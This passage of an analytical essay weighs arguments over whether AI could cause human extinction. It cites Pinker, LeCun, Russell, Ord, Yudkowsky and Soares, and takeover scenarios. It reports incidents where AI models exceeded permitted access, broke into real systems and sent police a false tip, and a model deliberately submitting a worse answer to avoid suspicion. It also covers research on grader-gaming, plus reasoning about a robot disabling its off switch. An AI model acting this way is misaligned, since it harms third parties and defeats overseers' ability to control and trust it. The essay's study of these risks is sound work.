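- It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
- It would have to control the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep itself running after the people who maintained it were dead.

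Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but he thinks someone could build one that had them all, perhaps by accident. He still opposes shutting down AI development.

A planner could treat the list as a set of early signs. Some of them also appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which lists abilities that AI would have to improve, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and gaining access to real-world systems. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that present systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. The fourth capability on the list may take longest to appear, since an AI without people would need machines that could repair power stations and replace worn-out computers.

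In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a group that campaigns on these risks, objects that the RAND team got the order of events wrong. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everybody and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in this way could then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time, and could order people to do the killing.

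This is a good objection to the fourth capability in particular. An AI that ruled people could keep them alive as maintenance workers until it had built replacements. The Rotterdam comparison is weaker, because the German army was already in the country and had been fighting the Dutch for days. The Observatory doesn't explain how an AI would get into a similar position, and admits its account is speculative. Other critics dispute the first capability, because they expect an AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

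### Experiments on imagined futures

The RAND team could calculate how many people a disease would leave alive, but they had no data on how people would behave around such an AI. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose that researchers collect this kind of data by putting volunteers into simulations of a future technology, varying one feature at a time, and measuring what the volunteers do.

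Their best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It gathered over 40 million decisions from around the world. Related surveys found that people want driverless cars to save as many lives as possible, but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. A novelist might have guessed at that conflict but couldn't have measured it. In other experiments, researchers secretly controlled a humanoid robot that played the volunteers' boss, to see whether the volunteers would obey it.

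Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may misjudge how they would react, that the real technology may turn out differently, and that society may change before it arrives. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions.

They therefore recommend technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes and have moderate effects that show up quickly. Their example of what to avoid is Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which supersonic flying cars lead to the collapse of nation states. No experiment lasts long enough to observe such a collapse, and a volunteer would have to imagine an entirely different world as well as the car.

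Scenarios in which AI transforms civilisation raise the same difficulty. The three researchers still want their colleagues to study AI, but advise them to choose narrower uses, such as self-driving cars or machines that decide which patients to treat first. They also warn that numbers from these experiments can look more precise than they are.

Researchers could test parts of a scenario that leads to extinction, though they can't test extinction itself. RAND's third capability depends on whether people would do what an AI asked, and the robot-boss experiments are directly relevant to that. They are only a start, because obeying a robot in a laboratory is very different from helping one release a pathogen.

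## The case that the danger is remote because nobody has to build it

The RAND team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it set out to. Some sceptics object that people would first have to build such a machine and put it in charge of something important, and nobody is forcing them to.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the best-known version of this case in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which he adapted for the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He thinks fear of the "Robopocalypse" comes from a muddled idea of intelligence, though he counts nuclear war and climate change as serious dangers.

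### Pinker's argument

Pinker first argues that intelligence, the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, is different from wanting anything in particular. People who fear a takeover often reason that a cleverer machine would tame or exterminate humans, as humans have done to many other animals. He says this fear makes about as much sense as fearing that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. Humans happen to have both intelligence and a taste for beating rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers designing a machine can leave the rivalry out. His example is the shmoo, a creature in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that cheerfully barbecues itself for people to eat.

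He then describes intelligence as a set of gadgets, each with knowledge about one kind of problem, rather than a single power that can grow without limit. A program that sorts millions of accounts, for example, has no knowledge of how to charm a date. To learn about the world, a machine has to propose explanations and test them, one subject at a time, and a faster chip doesn't remove the need for the tests. He therefore sees no sign of "foom", the nickname for a scenario in which an AI uses each gain in intelligence to make itself smarter still and is soon beyond anyone's control.

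The physical world would also slow a runaway AI. Pinker borrows this point from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that has designed a faster processor for itself. Somebody still has to manufacture the processor, in a factory that needs materials from all over the world, a lot of energy, and rooms with airlocks and filters. Without human help, Pinker says, the AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat".

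In *2001*, the surviving astronaut disables HAL with a screwdriver. Pinker admits that anyone can imagine a computer without that weakness, one that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamper-proof", but his remedy is to not build one.

Finally, he takes up the fear that an AI would do harm by obeying too literally. If people told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, it might flood a town, and if they asked for paper clips, it might turn them into paper clips. Pinker thinks these stories refute themselves. They assume that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would be silly enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and that an AI able to rewire brains couldn't understand a simple request. Real engineers, he says, develop a technology in small steps, test it before using it, and keep adjusting it. He quotes Stuart Russell, a computer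 scientist at Berkeley, who remarked that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges.

Russell doesn't share Pinker's confidence in testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. An AI more capable than people would be much harder to test, because the testers would have to simulate all the ways it could use the world.

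Russell also described an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. LeCun had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had given that up years ago and, when asked why, said it was the incorrect objective. Facebook noticed and corrected its mistake, which is how Pinker says engineering works, but only after billions of people had used the system.

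### Minds without a survival instinct

LeCun still agrees with much of Pinker's case. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems did not evolve and so never needed one. They add that even in nature, intelligence and dominance don't always go together. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. If humans had evolved from either, people might not expect a clever machine to want to rule.

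Critics answer that a machine may resist being switched off simply because it can't finish its task once it is off. Pinker called this argument fallacious in his debate with Russell. He noted that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend the colony. These examples show that a complex system needn't protect itself, but they leave open whether a future AI would.

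Zador and LeCun's worst case is a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots. They reassure readers that these robots would "remain under our command", so people would have only themselves to blame. That answers the robot-uprising story, but not the fear that people could use AI to wipe each other out.

LeCun told the journalist Billy Perrigo that building a drive to dominate into an AI would be "really stupid" and that nobody would buy the result. If someone did it anyway, he expected smarter, well-behaved AIs to defeat the bad one, much as police stop criminals. Perrigo objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI.

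In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compared the fear of a sudden takeover to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. Airliners became safe over decades of careful engineering, and most technology does develop this way. But investigators learned a lot from crashes, and nobody would be left to learn from an AI disaster that caused human extinction.

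### Checkpoints and imagination

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, develops the point about physical limits. The four AI researchers, from Google and two Montreal universities, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and they don't call extinction impossible. They look at how one species has wiped out another: by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. They find that AI does none of these at present. People supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and its carbon emissions are small compared with those of construction and transport.

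The last of RAND's four capabilities is the ability to keep running without people. For that, an AI would need machines to run the mines, the shipping, the power plants and the chip factories. Robotics is developing more slowly than software, so building these machines would take a long time, and each major step would give people a "natural checkpoint" at which to intervene. Until then, a superintelligence would presumably keep humans alive because it would depend on them, as humans depend on plants for oxygen.

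This is probably the best argument for expecting some warning. But a checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and stop there. A company that automates a mine does it to save money, and its directors are unlikely to think they are deciding anything about human survival.

In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues mention this to show that a less intelligent species can wipe out more intelligent ones. The example is less comforting than it first appears, because it also shows that a species can do this without hostility or any other motive.

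They compare the case for making AI extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager could justify almost anything. Pinker similarly asks whether people should also guard against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether it was a good idea. The comparison with Pascal works against anyone who relies on a minuscule probability, but it doesn't show that the probability of AI extinction is minuscule.

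Jesus Diaz, a screenwriter and producer, offers the most sweeping reassurance. In a 2023 Fast Company article, he wrote that people shouldn't fear any of the AI disasters that experts and novelists have described, because "if we can imagine them, we can also ward them off" with safeguards such as kill switches and new laws. He recalled that futurists in 1950 expected polio to be one of the great plagues of the 21st century, and that Jonas Salk created a vaccine three years later.

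However, somebody had to make that vaccine, and imagining a danger is only the start. Russell told Pinker that people had warned about fossil fuels a hundred years ago and no one took them seriously.

Diaz makes an exception for "the unimaginable scenario", which he thinks nobody can prevent. He considers it the great danger from AI, since a system much more capable than people could come up with millions of plans that no human would think of. This exception removes most of the reassurance in his argument, because it covers more as AI improves. But he goes too far in saying that nothing can be done, since a locked door can keep out a burglar whose plan the owner never guessed. Declining to build the machine would likewise protect people from all its possible plans, including those they can't imagine.

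### Two readings of "Don't build one"

Pinker's advice could be a prediction that nobody would deliberately make a doomsday machine (the narrow reading) or that humanity will refrain from building any AI that might turn out to be one (the broad reading).

His text supports only the narrow reading. The computer he describes is malevolent and tamper-proof by definition, so whoever built it would know what it was. He doesn't ask anyone to refrain from building AI in general. In the debate with Russell he said its benefits could be "stupendous", and he looked forward to machines that do dangerous jobs and help old people live at home. LeCun's remark that nobody would buy a domineering AI is also narrow.

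LeCun came closer to the broad reading in June 2023, at a press event in Paris. Fortune (2023) reported that he saw "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but that he trusted experts to keep them safe. "And if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said. For that to work, the builders would have to realise in time that the machine was unsafe, and those who did would have to convince everyone else able to build it not to.

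The narrow reading doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. A company could build an AI for ordinary commercial reasons and mistakenly believe it was safe, without anyone having set out to make a doomsday machine. To conclude from "don't build one" that extinction is unlikely, a sceptic needs the broad reading, under which people hold back even from building a machine that looks useful and whose danger is disputed.

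Pinker doesn't defend that prediction, and he doesn't need it if his other arguments succeed. His points about motives, physical limits and testing are meant to show that people can safely build very capable AI. If he is right about them, "Don't build one" is just a quick way to dismiss a machine from a film, and it can't replace those arguments if they fail.

### Avoidable and unlikely

A formula makes the difference clearer. It leaves aside other routes to extinction, such as people using a weaker AI to make weapons:

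P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction | built)

Here P(built) is the probability that someone builds a superintelligence, and P(extinction | built) is the probability that everyone dies if someone does. Pinker's arguments about motives, physical limits and testing mostly lower P(extinction | built), while the broad reading of "Don't build one" lowers P(built).

Suppose a sceptic thinks people are worried enough about superintelligence to leave it alone, and so puts P(built) at 0.1. If P(extinction | built) is 0.2, the probability of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 percent. The sceptic publishes this figure and people are reassured. Legislators drop their safety bills, investors stop hesitating, and P(built) rises to 0.9. The probability of extinction is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or 18 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the machine. Reassured engineers might also do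 less testing, which would raise P(extinction | built).

The numbers are illustrative, and no single article is likely to have an effect nearly that large. But reassuring people about a danger can help bring it about, which is the reverse of Brin's self-preventing prophecy.

How much this matters depends on why P(built) is low. If superintelligence is impossible or could never make money, P(built) will stay low even if people stop worrying. But if P(built) is low because worried people are holding back, it will stay low only while they remain worried.

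A danger can be easy to avoid and still be likely. Nobody has to drive drunk, and the remedy is as simple as Pinker's, yet drunk drivers kill thousands of people every year.

### Forecasts that count the response

The sceptics can reasonably reply that a forecast should include what people will probably do. An insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down takes the fire brigade into account. If people are likely to notice that an AI is dangerous and stop, a forecaster is right to give extinction a lower probability.

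Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, does this in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. He explained his figures in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause within a hundred years at one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, through extinction or something like an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

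Ord's estimate of one in six takes account of the efforts he expects people to make. If people mostly kept ignoring the dangers, he would put the risk at about one in three. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove. He gives the lower number as his main estimate because a best guess that includes people's reactions is "just what a probability normally means", and because it is hard to say what carrying on as usual would involve.

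Ord's estimate for AI has the same form as the formula above. He gave a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future, which makes 10 percent. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing available to it, so his probability of extinction from AI must be below 10 percent.

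The figure is also rough. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, quotes Ord's warning that each number could easily be three times too high or too low, and notes that the book never says exactly which AI disasters the 10 percent covers. Ord thinks that someone who said 2 percent wouldn't be very far from his view and should take much the same actions.

Ord accounts honestly for people's response to the danger by giving two estimates of the risk: one in six, which assumes they respond, and one in three, which assumes they don't. He expects them to respond because near misses and visible signs of danger will alarm them. Anyone who took the one in six as a reason to relax would undermine the assumption behind it. Pinker's article doesn't estimate what the risk would be without a response.

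Russell is more optimistic than many people would expect. He told Pinker he didn't find it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He expected early warnings, after which people would either make the technology provably safe or put very strong restrictions on it. This is a defensible form of the broad reading. But Russell added that people can't fix failures that nobody is willing to discuss. Pinker agreed that people need to anticipate failures and allowed that "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community", though he still thought the usual examples were absurd.

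Ord also considered the hope that nobody would switch on an obviously dangerous machine, but he thinks this is less reliable than people might like. Governments built nuclear weapons partly because the destruction would be mutual. With AI, the evidence will probably remain uncertain, so one developer may put the risk at 50 percent and another at 2 percent, and the second will go ahead. P(built) therefore depends less on what the average expert believes than on what the least worried group with enough money and skill believes, and competition between companies or countries adds further pressure to build.

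### What has changed since 2018

Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought such a project would be "commercially dubious" and the concept "barely coherent". Of his factual premises, this one has held up worst. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes a race between OpenAI and DeepMind, which Anthropic joined and which in 2023 became a race between the largest companies on Earth. Investors have backed this work even though the concept may still be unclear.

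The AI systems of 2018 were, in Pinker's words, idiot savants with little ability to handle problems they weren't set up to solve. That is no longer true of AI either. In July 2026, Ord discussed with Robert Wiblin an AI that had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

Pinker held to his view after ChatGPT appeared. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that discussions of the threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and several other fields.

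Some of Pinker's premises have held up better. People still have to build and supply the factories that make chips. Ord told Wiblin that an intelligence explosion from AI improving itself is credible but probably won't happen. He also thinks a superintelligence fresh from a data centre might be like a brilliant graduate with no work experience, who would need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. This is close to Pinker's point that knowledge comes from dealing with the world.

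Pinker was also partly right about machines that take every order literally. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they rarely misunderstand a request as badly as the robots in his examples. Ord thinks the challenge now is to make AI systems care about ethics, rather than to give them enough information about it.

The biggest change is in P(built). In 2020, Ord thought there was an even chance that AI would surpass humanity within a century. By July 2026, his median date for AI systems capable of taking over the world was 2038. He now favours a moratorium on superintelligence. This amounts to Pinker's "Don't build one", read broadly, as a policy that people would have to adopt and enforce.

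## The case that extinction is a real risk without the film plot

Most people who think the risk of extinction is high if advanced AI is built agree with Pinker that a machine is unlikely to hate anyone, but they think it could kill everyone anyway.

### Indifference

The careful writers Eden reviewed worry about an indifferent machine rather than a hostile one. He explains the difference with examples of how people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages without ill will, because people like bacon. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to. People building a motorway don't hesitate over an anthill.

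Eden expects indifference to grow with the gap in intelligence. That is doubtful as a general rule, since people are much more intelligent than whales and many now work to protect them. But these efforts began only after whalers had killed most of the animals in several species.

Eden argues against the hostile machine using Occam's razor, the principle of assuming no more than you need, since nobody has explained why a machine would suddenly develop hatred. The same reasoning rules out assuming sympathy, which is why he considers an AI without human feelings the more serious threat. This argument is weaker now than in 2016, because today's systems learn from human writing and may pick up some hatred and sympathy from it.

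Eden recommends *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* as a better story to have in mind than *The Terminator*. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, doesn't know how to stop it, and floods the house.

The main argument goes like this:

1. Developers train an AI towards goals that they can't fully specify.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an AI that stays switched on and gains resources.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could act on this even if people tried to stop it.
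4. People would die because they, or the things they need to live, were in the way.

### Goals nobody chose

Developers don't write a modern AI's goals line by line. They reward outputs that look right, and the AI may learn something that merely tends to accompany those outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known examples. One AI was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Another, trained to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

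Pinker objects that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. It probably would, but it could still pursue a different goal, just as a salesman can understand that a customer wants a cheap phone and still work for the commission. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip story from 2003, which Eden quotes, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing an AI's goals, and it ends up pursuing paperclips above everything else without having misread an order.

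Yann LeCun makes the better objection that engineers can correct such mistakes. In a public discussion from about 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he argued that people have been fixing bad values for thousands of years. They teach children how to behave and pass laws to restrain corporations. He expected machines to be much easier to correct, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

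Stuart Russell replied that the standard way of building AI assumes somebody has already found the right objective, which he saw no hope of doing in advance. He wants machines that are unsure what people value and so leave alone anything whose value is unclear. LeCun's approach may still work if people notice the mistake in the objective and the machine lets them fix it.

### Fetching the coffee

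The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive in advanced AI, and Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers call it *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. For example, someone who wants to cure cancer and someone who wants to win an election both benefit from raising money and staying alive. Eden notes that Omohundro's version assumes, among other things, that the AI improves itself and tries to maximise some measure of success.

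Russell answered LeCun and Zador's point about survival instincts with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that pressing the button is part of the best plan for getting the coffee and requires "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the probability that the person switches it off first. The robot's expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is one in a million.

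Zador objected that Russell had ignored the danger to the robot, because people would retaliate, perhaps with protector robots of their own. LeCun argued that any competent engineer would add a safeguard against harming people, and compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes.

Both objections fit into the same sum. Let *r* be the probability that retaliation stops the delivery, and *c* a penalty that the engineers subtract if the robot harms someone. Pressing the button now has an expected score of 1 − *r* − *c*, so the robot presses it only if

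*p* > *r* + *c*

Any penalty of 1 or more keeps the person safe, because *p* can't be higher than 1, so LeCun is right that this robot is easy to fix. But as an AI becomes more capable of avoiding retaliation, *r* falls towards zero, and people have only the penalty to protect them. The penalty applies only to harms that the engineers thought of. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The robot would incur no penalty for harming people, but Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

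LeCun also said that the robot loses its interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of delivering coffee, but another participant gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. That job never ends, and it is closer to what a company would pay for.

Zador thought that killing people was a valid but very odd solution. He compared it to choosing 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. An AI looking for any answer would probably settle on 2 and 2, but one looking for the highest possible score would choose the odd pair if it scored even slightly better.

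The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, summing up the discussion, suspected that the participants really differed in their tolerance for risk. LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to everyone's lives.

### Means and motive

An AI with a reason to seek power may still be unable to get it. LeCun argued that even a superintelligent machine has to obey physics and is vulnerable to attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He expected well-behaved AIs to defeat a bad one because, he claimed, a specialised machine always beats a general one with similar computing power. That claim looks weaker now that general language models have replaced many specialised programs. But the RAND team struggled to find a method that would reach every last person, which supports his broader point that physical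 limits constrain even a superintelligent machine.

People who expect the AI to win usually stress that it could think faster than any human opponent, copy itself in minutes, and look for weaknesses that nobody knew about.

The last step is probably the weakest, because an AI that had already won might leave people alone. They would use land and energy that could serve its goal, and they might build a rival, but a superintelligence could keep a few million people alive with very little of its resources. The usual reply is that a truly indifferent machine wouldn't give up even that much. Humans hunted the sea mink to extinction, although sparing it would have required little sacrifice.

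That reply holds only if the AI is completely indifferent to people. If training gave it even a slight concern for them, it might set aside a continent for them. Such an outcome could still be terrible, because humanity could lose its future without going extinct. Eden mentions a well-meaning AI that misunderstands what people value and decides they would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

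Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are confident in all of these steps. Their thesis is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". They don't claim that any existing AI could kill everyone.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. According to Kraus, the argument starts from the claim that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers use a simple procedure to adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can work out from the numbers how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its character.

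They argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. Its goals may surprise its makers. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people also crave ice cream. A superintelligence with equally strange goals would have little use for humans, who would be as outmatched in a war against it as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would be against a modern army.

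Kraus finds this vivid but thinks it leaves three questions open.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI alignment to work on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers can't easily repair a probe after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than anyone can react, and an attacker needs only one gap in a defence. Kraus replies that analogies can also make the problem look easier. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can pause it, run tests and make changes.

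He also thinks AI itself could help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to find the solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a right solution from a wrong one. This seems too strong, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have found, although checking is harder if the AI supplying it has reasons to mislead them.

**Would a misaligned AI win?** The book illustrates the takeover with a long story about an AI called Sable. Kraus observes that people could strengthen every obstacle Sable gets past. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could read everything a powerful one writes. Billions of other AI agents might also resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with each other against humans, but their prediction depends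 on alignment being as hard as they think.

Kraus expects much disruption before superintelligence, including job losses, scams and perhaps bioterrorism, any of which could push governments to act. Developers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars, because people can safely test an AI only while it can't yet kill them. Kraus asks why there should be such a clean break between AIs that can't kill people and AIs that can. If progress is gradual, early tests should remain informative for longer.

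Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, that figure would require a credence of about 0.998 in the pessimistic answer to each of the three questions, given the earlier answers (0.998^3 ≈ 0.994). Someone who gave each pessimistic answer 0.5 would arrive at 12.5 percent. The book's thesis requires near-certainty on every question, but taking the risk seriously requires much less. Kraus reaches a similar conclusion and thinks it is too early for sceptics to declare victory.

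### Starving in a machine economy

Everyone could also die without any AI seizing power. Critch and Tsimerman classify extinction scenarios by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody. They call the last kind *unintentional omnicide*.

In their example, language models take over business correspondence in 2026 because they are cleverer and more patient than human staff. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and soon make up about 2 percent of the human-shaped figures in big cities, or roughly 160,000 robots in a city of 8 million people. Many people come to see their robots as friends, and some countries grant them legal rights. Voters like AI politicians, who at first work through human stand-ins and later hold office themselves.

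By 2030, robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all valuable work and buy most of what the economy produces. Humans become a minority of both customers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops, so landowners stop farming, and pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years.

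The killing of the protesters makes the example less accidental, but Critch and Tsimerman would still count it as unintentional because most people die from the loss of farming, which nobody set out to cause. The example doesn't involve RAND's first capability, an AI that adopts extinction as a goal.

The timetable is very fast, but the order of events matters more than the dates. Farm subsidies might not prevent the food shortage. Governments support unprofitable farms partly to make sure their people can eat, because hungry people vote and riot. In the scenario, people have given up their political power before food runs short, so the subsidies would have to continue under a government that no longer needed human support. The crucial decision is therefore to give machines votes and public office. It would be one of the easier decisions to notice and refuse, provided that people didn't wait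 until they were a minority.

### What AI systems have done so far

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have reported a series of real incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes how the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool. The models did these things on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

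Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which included a claim to remember seeing "someone matching the description", although the web page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

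This is a small example of the problem with *c* in the coffee sum. Anthropic had listed the harms it could think of, and the model did something that wasn't clearly on the list. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic says all of these actions had minimal impact.

Anthropic regards earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests as much more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. In a separate UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),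 the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In its September assessment of the earlier incidents, Anthropic tested whether the model had attacked because it thought everything was part of the exercise. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked.

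None of the incidents in that September assessment was an attempt to gain power. The models did not abandon the exercise, work with other AI agents or try to hide the evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop. Their behaviour is closer to that of Eden's motorway builders than to Skynet's. The incidents support the claim that an AI can do harm while single-mindedly pursuing a task, but they are not evidence that an AI will try to stay switched on or take control. Anthropic has an interest in describing its products' failures as narrow.

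Other evidence about concealment is less reassuring. In a follow-up to its blackmail tests, Anthropic has described simulations in which agents altered records and hid a code change. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

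Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether training gives a model the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model with the goal of getting a high score will behave identically to one with the goal of doing what its developers want.

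The team separated the two by changing what models believed. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. All the copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

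| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would score well. The trend was similar for trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

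This is direct evidence for the first step of the argument, and it weakens the case for Pinker's confidence in testing. A model that optimizes for graders' approval will do well on safety tests for the wrong reason, and the tests won't show how it behaves when nobody is grading. More varied tests may not help, since the model can optimize for those graders' approval too.

The results have limits. The versions of o3 had none of the safety training that companies normally add, and Højmark and colleagues make claims only about the kinds of task they tested, most of which involved coding. Seeking a high score is also very different from seeking to take over. The researchers suggest that a model seeking high scores might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the grading, but their experiment doesn't test that.

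### What AI researchers estimate

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 16 percent.

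Another group of respondents answered a version that named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The researchers' answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording.

Both versions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the figures for extinction alone should be lower. Only about 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and they answered three years ago, when AI agents could do far less than they can now. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, so the survey is better evidence that concern is common among AI researchers than of the size of the risk.

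## Does a detailed story show that an outcome is likely?

A detailed story about AI killing everyone can't be more likely than the bare statement that AI might do so, though it often sounds more likely. Each detail that a writer adds either lowers the chance that the whole story comes true or leaves it unchanged.

### The conjunction rule

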